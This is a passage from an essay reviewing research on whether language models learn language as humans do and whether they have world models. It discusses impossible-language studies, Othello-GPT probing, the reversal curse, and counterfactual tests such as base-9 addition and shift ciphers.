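Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They took BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child hears, and made each impossible language by applying a rule to every sentence.

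- Shuffles change the order of the tokens. In the harshest version, every sentence gets its own random order. In another, all sentences of the same length get the same scrambled order. Milder versions scramble tokens only within small groups of three, five or ten.
- Reversals turn the whole sentence backwards, or only the part after a randomly placed marker.
- Hops remove the ending from a verb and put a marker for singular or plural four tokens or four words later. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In the comparison language, the S comes straight after "clean".

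They then trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with a little over 100 million parameters, from scratch five times on each language. They measured its perplexity on 10,000 unseen sentences at intervals during training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.2 would have a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

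The learning curves separated clearly after about 500 training steps. Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the shuffles fixed by sentence length and then the shuffles within small groups. It was lowest throughout for ordinary English. The reversed languages were much closer to their comparison language, and the hop languages barely differed from theirs. In a finer test of the hop languages, models predicted the S best when it came straight after the verb, but they also learned to predict it four places later. Kallini and colleagues suggest that next-token training favours languages in which related words are close together, as they tend to be in human languages.

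This result contradicts "equal facility" as a general claim, at least for GPT-2. But Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, point out that a random shuffle has no structure for anyone to learn. A shuffle fixed by sentence length is in effect a different random language for every length, so it is naturally harder to learn than one language. In their view, the impossible languages that a model learns easily are the ones that matter, because a good model of a human learner should struggle with every impossible language. This objection is strong because Chomsky's argument is about simple rules that no human language uses, such as reversal and counting, and Kallini and colleagues found only small differences on those.

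Later studies have found evidence on both sides. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every altered version throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But GPT-2 did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for it than English shuffled in groups of three.

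Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a more negative result from GPT-2. They made six changes to each of nine languages, and the real language was easier for GPT-2 to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Unlike Kallini and colleagues, they did not start training gradually, and they also split text into tokens differently. They concede that such choices could change the result, which would mean that GPT-2's bias toward real languages is weak.

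Results from the small 2026 experiments are also mixed. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) found that GPT-2 had much more trouble with reversed English than with normal English. On BabyLM, a rule that placed the negation according to whether the number of words was odd or even made little difference. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, learned all the versions about equally well, which may help explain Mitchell and Bowers's 2020 result. However, Wang and Ma trained each model only once. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that real language was easier for its models than some impossible languages and harder than others.

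All of these models are tiny compared with GPT-4. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models than these. The table shows, for each change to English, the percentage by which perplexity was higher than for the comparison language.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
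| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

For the largest model, the penalty for reversal and counting almost disappears. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models are closer than small ones to what Chomsky described. The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because Llama and Qwen had trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before the researchers gave them the altered English. They may have learned to decode a disguised version of a language they had been trained on, while a child learning an impossible language would have no earlier language to draw on.

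On the whole, Chomsky and colleagues overstated their claim, since scrambled languages were usually harder than real ones for the transformers in these studies. They seem to have been closer to the truth about reversal and counting.

### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Another way to test whether a model can tell possible from impossible language is to ask it. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reports asking ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 ten times whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, before GPT-4's release. Half the sentences broke a rule of grammar. One of these was about a stolen trophy and an athlete whom a restaurant had hired as its spokesman, but it left out the verb for what the athlete had done with the trophy.

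The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered yes to about three-quarters of the questions, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Their answers also often changed when a question was repeated. The 80 people who took the same test were much better at identifying the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent with repetition.

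Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, thought that prompting a model with questions about grammar was the wrong way to measure what it knows. Hu and Levy (2023) had already explained why in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A researcher can directly measure whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checking whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". If the researcher instead asks which word should come next, the model also has to interpret the question and report on its own predictions. Hu and Levy found that the two methods often disagreed, and that reading the probabilities generally gave results at least as good as asking. Similarly, many people speak a language fluently but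 can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

Hu and colleagues therefore paired each of Dentella's sentences with a version that differed only in the relevant piece of grammar. The two GPT-3 models gave the grammatical version a higher probability almost every time. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, like the one about the trophy, and people scored below chance on those too. Hu and colleagues also repeated the direct question with the exact instructions people had received. GPT-4 and a newer GPT-3.5 model then scored higher than people, by Dentella's own standard of what was correct.

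Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it. They looked for a probability cut-off that would sort single sentences into good and bad, and the best cut-off was right only 58% to 60% of the time. But a sentence's total probability falls as it gets longer and as its words get rarer, so a long good sentence will often score below a short bad one. Even a model with perfect grammar would do badly on this test. Chomsky made a related point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but very improbable.

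Leivada and colleagues' objection to the marking is better. Hu and colleagues told the models to answer C for correct or N for not correct, and accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a right answer. It is hard to imagine a person answering like that. But Leivada and colleagues did not report a recount, so it is unclear how much the scores would change. Hu and colleagues still have the stronger argument on whether models learn grammatical rules from text. Dentella and colleagues showed that the systems of early 2023 were bad at reporting those rules.

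### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would be the one talking. Without "Bill", "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that he is too stubborn for anyone to talk to. Removing "an apple" from "John ate an apple" causes no such change, since John is still the one eating. Chomsky and colleagues argue that the right reading depends on rules of syntax, whereas a machine learning program relies on analogies between surface patterns. They conclude that the program "may well" take John to be the one who refuses to talk in the shortened sentence.

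The essay includes a long exchange in which Watumull questions ChatGPT about the ethics of transforming Mars, but no answer from ChatGPT about John. The misreading was a guess about what the program would do. The sentence about John is no longer much use as a test, because the New York Times printed it with the correct reading, and later models may well have trained on both.

A fair test would need new sentences of the same form, preferably ones in which common sense favours the wrong answer, such as "The babysitter is too tired to read to." This means that the babysitter is too tired to be read to, although babysitters usually do the reading. The sentence about Eliza and her cast comes fairly close to such a test, because it was new and its meaning depends on its structure. GPT-4 failed to diagram it and o1 succeeded, but diagramming a sentence is harder than understanding it, so GPT-4's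 failure does not show that it would have misread the sentence about John.

### What a language model can reveal about children

Steven Piantadosi replied to Chomsky in 2023 with a paper called "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". He argued that language models learn grammar from text without a built-in universal grammar. He also thought that they should count as theories of language, and better ones than Chomsky's school had produced.

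Chomskyans answer that a system trained on vast amounts of data is no evidence of how children learn from very little. BabyLM has about 100 million words, while Jia and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 was trained on 9 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, on the order of 100,000 times as much. A child might need an innate grammar because nobody can supply that much speech.

Piantadosi's argument counts against the essay's statement that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data", at least if a model can learn the rules without having to state them. It is much weaker against the argument from children's limited experience, which was always more important to Chomsky. Models trained on a child-sized amount of text are better evidence on that question. Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on about that much text, and the models learned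 a fair amount of grammar, but it is still an open question how close such models can come to matching a five-year-old.

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) take a more modest position than Piantadosi's. They propose using models as instruments, so that even a model's failures to match people would be useful. Researchers would adjust a model's design until it had difficulty learning the same languages that people do, then ask what the adjustment corresponds to in the human mind. For example, transformers have near-perfect memory for long stretches of text, so weakening that memory might bring them closer to human learners.

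Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, rejects Chomsky's framework altogether. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On that definition, a program that predicts text well is a good model of language, but the definition leaves the question about children unanswered.

The scientific dispute has little bearing on how capable GPT-4 was. A pocket calculator adds correctly even though it doesn't explain how children learn to add. Similarly, if a model learned backwards English as easily as English, that would count against it as a model of a child's mind, but would hardly make it worse at English. Chomsky and colleagues conflated the two questions, and included "linguistic incompetence" in their closing list of ChatGPT's faults. Even Dentella and colleagues, who share much of their outlook, accepted that language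 models' output is largely grammatical.

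## Does a language model contain a model of the world?

Whether GPT-4 had a model of the world matters more to what it could do than whether it learned language as a child does, because a system that has only learned which words go together should fail when a situation differs from anything in its training text. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published in December 2022, Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would suffer from "an inability to construct internal models of how the world works".

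Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes the opposite view from Marcus. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) quotes him as saying that text is a projection of the world, and that a network trained to predict text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and the people in it. Marcus and Sutskever could both be partly right, because people use "world model" to mean at least three different things.

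### Three uses of the term

In the loosest sense of the term, a world model is a record of a situation, such as which room a character is in, held in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The network uses this record to choose its next token, and a researcher who knows where to look can read it.

In a more demanding sense, a system has a model of a domain if everything it produces fits one set of rules about that domain. For example, someone who knows Manhattan will give the same directions from a street corner to a destination no matter how they got to that corner. A system could keep good track of where it is and still fail this test of consistency.

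LeCun's use of "world model" comes from robotics and reinforcement learning. He means a function that takes the present state of the world, s(t), and a possible action, a(t), and returns the state that would follow, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that a system can plan if it can predict "what the world is going to be after you take an action". It tries out actions in the model and picks the one with the best predicted result.

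Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, that sorts models by the questions they can be used to answer. The lowest level is a table of memorised answers. A map of the solar system can show which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell puts language models' knowledge of places and dates at the level of the map, and their ability to follow who is doing what in a story nearer the orrery. In early 2025 she knew of little evidence that they contain anything like a simulator.

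People on both sides tend to show something about one kind of model of the world and then claim a result about another. For example, proof that a network keeps track of a board game doesn't show that it can predict what a falling glass will do.

### What Marcus and LeCun denied

Marcus wanted AI systems to have reliable models of the things they discuss, in a form that programmers could access and outside software could use. He predicted that GPT-4 would lack such models, and he called for new architectures with explicit knowledge at their core. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he later illustrated the complaint with an AI-generated video of two men playing chess, in which the man playing black slides his opponent's pawn several squares sideways. The clip is poor evidence about GPT-4, because a video generator is not a language model, but it clarifies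 his demand for a record of the pieces and rules that the system always consults. The loosest use of "world model" requires less, since a network might rely on an internal map that no programmer could easily read.

In March 2024, LeCun said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that it might be possible to build a world model by prediction, but most probably not by predicting words, because language carries too little information. A large model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. The total is about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times the model's training data.

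LeCun's comparison of what a child sees with the text used to train a language model is weaker than it looks. Most of what the eye takes in each second repeats the second before, whereas writing is already compressed, as Fridman objected. LeCun's figures have also changed and are now nearly equal, with 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the language model in his September 2025 slides, according to PPC Land. His argument about the kind of information is still decent, since people write down very little of what they know about handling objects.

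Yann LeCun illustrated this with examples from everyday physics in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. One was about reinforcement learning. A driver beside a cliff knows without trying it that turning the wheel the wrong way will send the car over the edge, while a system that learns only by trial and error would have to fall off thousands of times. For language models, he used the example of an object on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object obviously moves too, but he believed that no text in the world explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

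LeCun's example was a bad choice. Current chatbots answer the question easily, and can add that the object may slide if the push is sudden. Some of them may have trained on the interview, but a user can test for this by changing the example to a tray or a sledge. GPT-4's advice in 2023 about stacking eggs on a book was a harder case of the same sort. Text evidently contains more everyday physics than LeCun supposed.

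He also gave examples of physical tasks, which a correct written answer about a table doesn't address. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher on the first try.

LeCun's own proposal is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess at details that nobody could foresee, such as the texture of a carpet about to come into view. A JEPA converts both the full scene and a damaged copy of it into abstract representations and learns to predict the first representation from the second, so it can ignore such details. This may be a better way to train a robot, but that would not show that language models lack a world model. LeCun's separate argument that their errors accumulate token by token would not show this either.

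### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that predicting tokens can produce an internal map comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which keep changing.

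Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc was one token, so a game was like a sentence of up to 60 words. The researchers gave the network no information about the board, the rules, or which squares were next to each other. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

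They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They recorded its activations partway through many games and trained a much simpler program, called a probe, to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer misclassified 1.7%, compared with about a quarter when the same kind of probe was used on an untrained network.

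Mitchell (2025) recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not impress her, and she had a good reason. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself even if the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list. The probe's success would then not show that the network had worked out the board. The network might also contain the board and never use it.

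The next experiment deals with this much better. Li and colleagues took a game in progress and picked one square, such as one holding a white disc. They adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe read the square as black, then let the network finish its calculation. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even though the move list was the same. A network that relied only on patterns in move lists should have predicted the same moves as before.

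They did this for 1,000 positions that can arise in play. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible positions are better evidence because no game in the training data could have paired them with the right moves. The edit establishes that the network uses the board to choose moves, whereas a probe can at most show that the board is recoverable from the activations.

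Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of the remaining doubt about probes. They sorted the squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. Linear probes could then read the board with 99.5% accuracy, and simple vector arithmetic on the activations could control the network's moves. Mitchell changed her mind after this, having tried and failed with some collaborators to disprove it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

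In 2024, a group of student researchers reported that Othello-GPT seems to work out the board by adding up a great many local rules. One neuron, for example, stood for roughly the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". Some of the rules are unreliable and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares this "bag of heuristics" to Ptolemy's epicycles, which also predicted well. She points out that it would not carry over to a 10 × 10 board, whereas a person who knew the rules could switch at once. She concluded that the evidence for abstract world models in language models was not yet strong. That seems fair for abstract models, but the students' finding concerns how the network updates its map of the board and does not refute the evidence that it has a map and uses it.

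### From a board game to deployed models

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT looked for geographic maps inside Llama 2 models in "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023). They gave the models the names of places and trained linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes worked well on names they had not been trained on, so the models had learned from text roughly where and when things were. But the evidence came mainly from probes, which show less than the Othello edits do about whether a model uses the map to answer questions. A map of cities also stays the same from one sentence to the next, so *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Othello-GPT as an example of a network that tracks a changing situation.

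An experiment on GPT-4 supports the same conclusion. In "Connecting the Dots" (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and one unnamed city. The models could then name the city as Paris, although no training document identified it. This requires combining distances from many separate documents with some knowledge of where the known cities are. The researchers found this kind of inference unreliable, especially in the weaker models.

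Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) describes the closest equivalent to the Othello edit in a large commercial model. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found activity associated with Texas at an intermediate stage, before the answer "Austin". When they replaced this with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento" to the same prompt. So the model had identified the state and then its capital, rather than just recalling that Dallas goes with Austin.

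Two linked facts about Texas are a very small piece of the world, though, and Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Most of the clean evidence still comes from small networks, because someone who trains a network on Othello knows the true board at every move and can read every activation. Outsiders could not read GPT-4's activations, and for most text researchers have not agreed on what a correct internal record would contain.

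### Good routes from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's world model was consistent. They used data on Manhattan taxi rides to produce lists of directions, each starting with an origin and a destination. They then trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random routes to predict the next turn. Both almost always proposed a legal turn. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from its activations. By the standards of the early Othello work, these results would show that it had a map of Manhattan.

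The new tests check whether a network has a consistent map. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different roads and have the same destination can follow any of the same routes from there, so the network should permit the same continuations for both. It should also permit different continuations from places that differ.

Checking one turn at a time is not enough, because two places may allow the same next turn and differ only several turns later. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high, in which players drop discs into any column that is not yet full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

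| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two ways to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Recognises that different places differ (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% of turns changed at random | 69% | 99% |
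| Valid routes with 10% of turns changed at random | 8% | 100% |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map that the directions implied. Even the map from the network trained on random routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. A correct map with mistakes added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

The network trained on shortest routes navigated very well, but slight disruptions such as detours made it nearly useless. The skeptics had this kind of brittleness in mind. The result is also a reason not to read too much into probes, since a probe could find the taxi's position in a network whose map was incoherent.

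But the results depend heavily on the training data. A network trained only on efficient routes gets no examples of what happens after a wrong turn, whereas the one trained on random routes handled detours well. Likewise, the Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on the new, stricter tests, while the one they trained on championship games did badly. Ordinary text is presumably somewhere in between, since people write about mistakes as well as successes but don't cover every possibility.

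Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined who sat where. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 for treating the two sets alike. This is more direct evidence about GPT-4 than the Othello experiments provide, and it favours the skeptics. There are only six ways to seat three people, though, so a model that wrote out all six before answering might have done much better.

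### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the shape of the planets' orbits, and Newton explained them by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where the m's are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, whether a network can make the same step. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. To find the law behind its answers, they used a program that searches for formulas.

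The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), although a network that had learned gravity should have needed little help. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers ran it on a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

This result is striking, but the network could predict the data without learning about forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse, which Kepler's laws were enough to predict. A network that had learned the ellipses would have had a good model of that world without learning Newton's laws.

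The Othello part of the paper supports this reading. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seem to have learned mainly what they needed to know about the board to predict moves. Even so, a transformer first trained on moves was 96% accurate at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75% without that training. Predicting legal moves does not require counting discs, so some knowledge of the board carried over to a new task.

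The researchers also tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt did not say that the ten numbers were forces. The models could reason at any length, but most of their predictions for the other positions were poor. The right answer was a constant divided by the squared distance from the sun. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but knowing a law is a different ability from recognising when it applies, for people too. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each model was tested on only five solar systems.

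### The reversal curse

GPT-4 could often recall a fact in one direction but not in reverse, whereas a map that shows Paris north of Lyon also shows Lyon south of Paris. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it could not name her son when given her name.

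OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private people, but Llama-1 models without that training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The celebrity questions are an indirect test, because the researchers did not know exactly what was in GPT-4's training data. For a direct test, they trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", with 30 wordings of each. When the description came before the name in training, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 97% of the time. It almost never could when the name came first, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one of the invented names. Other model sizes and a larger dataset made no difference.

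GPT-4 easily reverses a fact that is in its prompt, so its trouble reversing facts from training comes from what it learned and not from its logic. This seriously weakens the idea that pretraining builds a single consistent picture of the world. At least some of what pretraining builds is more like a set of one-way associations.

Other researchers replied that the reversal curse comes from training models to predict text in one direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, while Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversals by also training on text with the word order reversed and the names left intact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports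 some success with two-way training where ordinary next-token training failed. So the curse does not apply to all neural networks. But GPT-4 was a next-token predictor, and a model trained on a fact in both directions does not have to infer one direction from the other.

Reasoning partly overcomes this limitation. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to think before answering. It became good at combining facts, such as that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, even with a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered. On some of these tasks it did about as well as when it had all the facts in its prompt. For pure reversals, it had to propose a name, recall what it knew about that person and check whether the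 description matched. It did much better than chance on these, but still much worse than with the facts in its prompt.

### Which denials survive

Marcus's claim that systems like GPT-4 cannot construct internal models is false as a general claim about next-token training, because Othello-GPT constructed one and used it. The experiments on Paris and Dallas make it likely that GPT-4 had at least one. Marcus had better reason to doubt that such models would be reliable and accessible to programmers. Researchers needed a specially trained probe to read even Othello-GPT's board, and developers had no comparable record to consult for GPT-4.

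The claim that a language model has no consistent model of the world holds up well for GPT-4, given its answers about seats and celebrities' parents. It is harder to judge for the reasoning models of 2026. They do research mathematics, where a single contradiction ruins a proof, so they can evidently follow one set of rules through a long text. That is weaker evidence about what their parameters contain, and the reversal results suggest that writing out their reasoning makes up for some of what the parameters lack.

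Whether LeCun's denial is correct depends on what the model has to predict. Othello-GPT meets his definition on a small scale, because a move in Othello is an action and the model works out the resulting board. He was wrong about objects on tables, and probably about most physical events that people often describe in writing. None of these experiments tests his claim about skills that people rarely put into words, such as loading a dishwasher. A robot that learned that skill from video would not refute him either, since he thinks video is the kind of data a machine needs.

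## Reasoning or recall: tests with altered problems

Many of GPT-4's critics in 2023 held that it succeeds when a problem resembles something in its training text and fails when it does not. Its trouble with reversed facts fits this hypothesis, and Kambhampati's phrase "approximate retrieval" describes much the same idea. Ordinary exam questions test the hypothesis poorly, because a model can get them right by reasoning or by recall, and outsiders could not search GPT-4's training data for the questions.

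A better way to distinguish reasoning from recall is to take a problem the model solves easily and change its surface details or rules so that the familiar answer is wrong but the method still works. A model that has learned the method should score about the same as before, while one that relies on recall should do much worse.

### Adding in base 9

To add 27 and 35 in ordinary base 10, a child first adds 7 and 5 to make twelve, which is one ten and two ones, so the child writes 2, carries 1 and gets 62. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8 and groups things in nines. Twelve is then one nine and three ones, so the child should write 3, carry 1 and get 63. Anyone who understands carrying only needs to change the number at which to carry, but a system that relies on stored sums will answer 62.

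*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit additions in each of five bases. It got all of them right in base 10 and 23% right in base 9. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it got 98% right in base 10 and 39% in base 9. They also checked that GPT-4 understood base 9 by asking it which number follows a given one (in base 9, 30 comes after 28). It answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding the instructions can explain only a small part of the gap.

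Wu and colleagues built similar pairs for their other tasks. Python, for example, numbers the characters in a piece of text from 0, so character 4 of "qrstu" is "u". The researchers invented a language called ThonPy, which is identical except that it counts from 1, so character 4 is "t". In a chess task, GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal on a normal board or one with the knights and bishops swapped. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores when it worked step by step.

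| Task | Familiar version | Altered version | Score, familiar | Score, altered | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a program does | Counts from 0 | Counts from 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Placing three objects by compass directions | Usual directions | Directions rotated by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |
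| Judging chess openings | Normal board | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so a score of 54% is barely better than guessing. In the compass test, GPT-4 could always say which way the new directions pointed, but it nearly always failed to put all three objects in the right places.

The scores also depended on how common each altered version is. Without step-by-step working, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, which programmers often use. It scored only 38% in base 11, although 11 is closer to 10 than 16 is. This is good evidence for the recall hypothesis, because the steps of addition are the same in every base.

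But a system that only recalled sums should have scored close to zero on base-9 addition. GPT-4's score rose to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Sixteen examples cannot supply the answers to a thousand other sums, so GPT-4 must already have had most of a general procedure for addition and needed help to apply it. Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 usually did better on the altered version of a problem when it did better on the familiar one. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, which fits their results better than reasoning alone or recall alone.

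The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in the method. Base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, because the sums have more digits on average. Other altered versions may be too easy. If the researchers replace "dogs" with "headphones" to make a set of premises absurd, a model can switch the words back and solve the original problem.

### Ciphers and likely answers

Wu and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-4 did well, whereas McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used the way language models are trained to predict where they should fail. They argued that a system trained mostly to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common online. It should also do better when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text, even if the task is purely mechanical.

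Shift ciphers can help test whether a model is reasoning or recalling. The writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves them back. All 25 possible shifts require the same operation. McCoy and colleagues found that shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large sample of web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on message boards use 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. A system that had learned to count letters along the alphabet would probably manage a shift of 2 if it could manage 1 and 3.

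"Embers of Autoregression" also kept the task the same and varied the hidden message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely English sentences and 13% of messages that were unlikely strings of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. Its wrong answers could be fluent, as when it decoded a remark about something not going to plan as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

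In the sorting task, GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. A control with numbers tested whether sorting backwards is harder in general, and GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, whereas descending order appears at least as often as ascending order. The familiarity of the task therefore explains the scores better than the direction of sorting does.

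GPT-4 had probably never seen most of the hidden sentences, likely or unlikely, so "recall" doesn't quite describe some of these results. It behaved more like someone reading bad handwriting, who guesses the words from the sense of the sentence and so misreads sentences that make no sense. Guessing this way helps with most text but causes errors when the right answer is odd.

The experiments do not show what GPT-4 could do at its best. McCoy and colleagues used the version OpenAI offered to programmers, and noticed that the chat version was much better at reversing lists. They also accepted that GPT-4 might do better on some of the tasks if it wrote out its working. They claimed that when models do make mistakes, the mistakes will follow this pattern.

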